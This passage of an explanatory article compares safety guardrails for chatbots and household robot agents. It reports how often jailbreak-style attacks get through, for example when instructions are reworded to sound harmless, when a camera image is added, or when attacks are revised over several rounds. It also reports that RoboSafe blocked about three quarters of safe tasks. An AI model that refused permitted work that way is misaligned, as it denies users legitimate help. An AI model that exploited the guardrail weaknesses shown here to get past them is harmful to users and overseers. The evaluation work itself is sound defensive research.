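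Checks on the finished plan came closer to independence, and Llama Guard's results matched it almost exactly. This may be partly because the plan contains information the instruction lacks. It may also be because a planner sometimes refuses, leaving no dangerous plan for the guardrail to flag. These refusals count as passing the guardrail but cause no harm, so they lower the observed rate relative to the prediction.

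### What the robot guardrails blocked

The guardrails differ in when they act and how they work. EMBGuard is a classifier trained to detect physical hazards. MADRA has several LLM agents debate the instruction. RoboGuard uses an LLM to turn safety rules into formal logic for the particular room, then checks the plan against those rules and requests a new plan if the first breaks one. AgentSpec applies fixed rules before each action, and RoboSafe has an LLM reason about each action before the agent takes it.

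These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Llama Guard and EMBGuard read the instruction, without images, and the time is relative to an agent without a guardrail on the safe tasks:

| Guardrail | Attacks passed | Harm occurred | Safe tasks blocked | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% | 0.91–2.22 |
| EMBGuard | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 0.91–2.22 |
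| MADRA | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 4.70 |
| RoboGuard | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 15.05 |
| AgentSpec | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% | Slightly over 1 |
| RoboSafe | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20.40 |

The range of 0.91 to 2.22 covers all eight versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard in the benchmark, including those that read plans or images.

RoboSafe intervened in 77.5% of attacks but also in 74.9% of safe tasks, so it hardly distinguished between them. With GPT-4o as the planner, the shares were 92.8% and 91.0%. Wang and colleagues describe RoboSafe as the strongest defence and credit its checks just before each action. AgentSpec also acts just before each action but let about 80% of attacks through, so timing alone can't explain why RoboSafe let so few through. When Llama Guard checked the instruction, it intervened in 59.7% of attacks and only 2.7% of safe tasks. A household could use a robot with that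 guardrail, though many attacks would still get through.

RoboGuard's figures are harder to interpret. It apparently intervened in only 7.3% of attacks, yet harm fell by 18 percentage points. The team attributes this to the agent's ability to replan safely even when the guardrail misses the danger at first. The two figures are consistent if the team counted an attack as passed when RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a safer one. In that case, its pass rate is not directly comparable to Llama Guard's because they measure different things.

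The ranking of the guardrails also depends on the attack. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard's text check let through 67% of instructions reworded to sound harmless, while EMBGuard's let through 35%. Llama Guard let through only 15% of instructions that an attacking model had revised over several rounds, while EMBGuard let through 65%.

### Images and timing

Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image made them worse at stopping attacks. With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of attacks that passed the plan check rose from 44.4% to 66.1% for Llama Guard and from 38.0% to 66.2% for EMBGuard. But the false positive rate fell from 21.7% to 11.7% for Llama Guard and from 31.1% to 19.4% for EMBGuard.

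With the image added, these guardrails became less accurate at telling attacks from safe tasks, not just more lenient. With text alone, the share of attacks that Llama Guard blocked was 34 percentage points higher than the share of safe tasks it blocked. With the image, the gap was 22 points. EMBGuard's gap fell from 31 points to 14. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects dominate the image and make the instruction seem safer.

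The benchmark also measures how much time late checks waste. When Llama Guard blocked an attack by reading the instruction, the run took 2–6% as long as the same task on an unguarded agent, compared with 30–88% when it blocked an attack by reading the plan, because the planner had already generated the plan. With late checks, a robot may also have carried out part of a dangerous plan before a guardrail stops the next action.

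How a guardrail decides also affects the delay. On safe tasks with GPT-4o as the planner, AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, and each version of Llama Guard and EMBGuard took less than a second per task. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. The added reasoning did not reliably improve safety. MADRA had the second-best defence with GPT-4o as the planner, but with DeepSeek-V3.2, both small classifiers did better than MADRA when given the instruction as text.

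### Rankings depend on weights

Benchmarks often combine security, efficiency and utility into a single score. Wang and colleagues scaled the 2025 results from 0 to 1, and a composite ranking of those results weights the three dimensions equally. A developer with different priorities may need a different ranking. Suppose one guardrail scores 0.9 for security, 0.2 for efficiency and 0.7 for utility, and another scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. If security counts double, the first ranks higher, at 0.675 to 0.65.

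The robot benchmark averages five measures: two for defence, two for usability and one for speed. All 12 configurations ranked in the same order with both planners. Llama Guard's text check on the instruction came first, and RoboSafe came last despite its low attack rates.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the two defence measures would have to make up about 87% of the score, instead of 40%, for RoboSafe to overtake Llama Guard. Few developers would choose that weighting for a household robot, since RoboSafe reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 61.9% to 20.7%.

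The speed score has a less obvious problem. The benchmark gives the fastest guardrail 1 and the slowest 0, and places the others between them:

speed score = (slowest − own time) / (slowest − fastest)

MADRA made the GPT-4o agent take 2.67 times as long, which gives a score of 0.51. It made the DeepSeek agent take 4.70 times as long but scored higher there, at 0.81, because the score is relative to the other guardrails and RoboSafe was much slower. Removing RoboSafe from the comparison would therefore change MADRA's score. An absolute limit, such as half a second per message, would be more useful to a developer who knows how long users will wait.

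### Hosted services and downloadable guards

Most of these guardrails are research systems or models that developers download. Many companies instead call a hosted service, which they can't inspect and which may change without notice. Islam and colleagues at the University of Arizona include one such service, OpenAI's Moderation API, in a comparison of guards on three public tests. These are the F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts:

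| Guard | Aegis2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.378 | 0.121 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.496 | 0.472 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.773 | 0.768 | not reported |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion parameters | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.713 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.748 |

OpenAI's service did worst on all three, but it was built for a somewhat different task. It detects kinds of content, such as hate and self-harm, so it can reasonably give a low score to a politely worded request for help with a crime. Its poor results are good evidence that a developer should not use it as the only check against jailbreaks, but they don't show much about how well it moderates comments on a website.

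Size mattered much more for Llama Guard than for GuardReasoner. The larger Llama Guard 3 scored nearly 30 points higher than the smaller one, while the larger GuardReasoner scored only one to three and a half points higher than its smaller version. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may help a small model use its capacity better. Its training data may also suit these tests better. Most of these scores come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

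The people who run these tests often have a product or method in the comparison. Islam and colleagues also tested their own guard, LR-Guard, and the 2025 comparison included SelfDefend. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev decision models with guardrails from Red Hat, which published the article. Enkrypt AI's comparison of commercial guardrails had the same weakness. The testers choose the prompts and settings and usually know their own system best, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

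### Fixed attacks and old models

The 2025 comparison is most reliable for large differences between guardrails on the same set of attacks. Its absolute rates are less useful now, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models most developers use in 2026. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself, so a guardrail would add less. It may also understand and answer disguised requests that Llama-3 could not follow.

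Some of the attack sets are small. In the Bengali set, only about 14 attacks succeeded against the unguarded Llama-3. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the guardrails recognise prompt injection, using 203 samples. With that many samples, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test can distinguish only guardrails whose rates differ substantially.

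The 2025 results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, so a consistent mistake in its judgments would affect every guardrail's attack success rate. The robot benchmark uses GPT-4o to plan, write some of the attacks and judge the results. Repeating the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the planner but not the judge.

Most of the attacks did not adapt to the guardrails. In the robot benchmark, one automated method optimised its prompts against a separate open model, and another revised its prompts for up to ten rounds using the planner's replies. A real attacker would change a prompt after a guardrail blocked it, but neither method did. A guardrail that happens to recognise one method's usual wording can do very well in such a test.

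*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier benchmark of guardrails, found that some defences could not handle new kinds of attack because their developers had used only a narrow range of jailbreaks. Studies generally find that attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed ones. The pass rates in these comparisons are therefore closer to a lower limit on a persistent attacker's success rate. Readers can use them to rule out a guardrail that fails against old, public attacks, but not to conclude that one will withstand a determined attacker.
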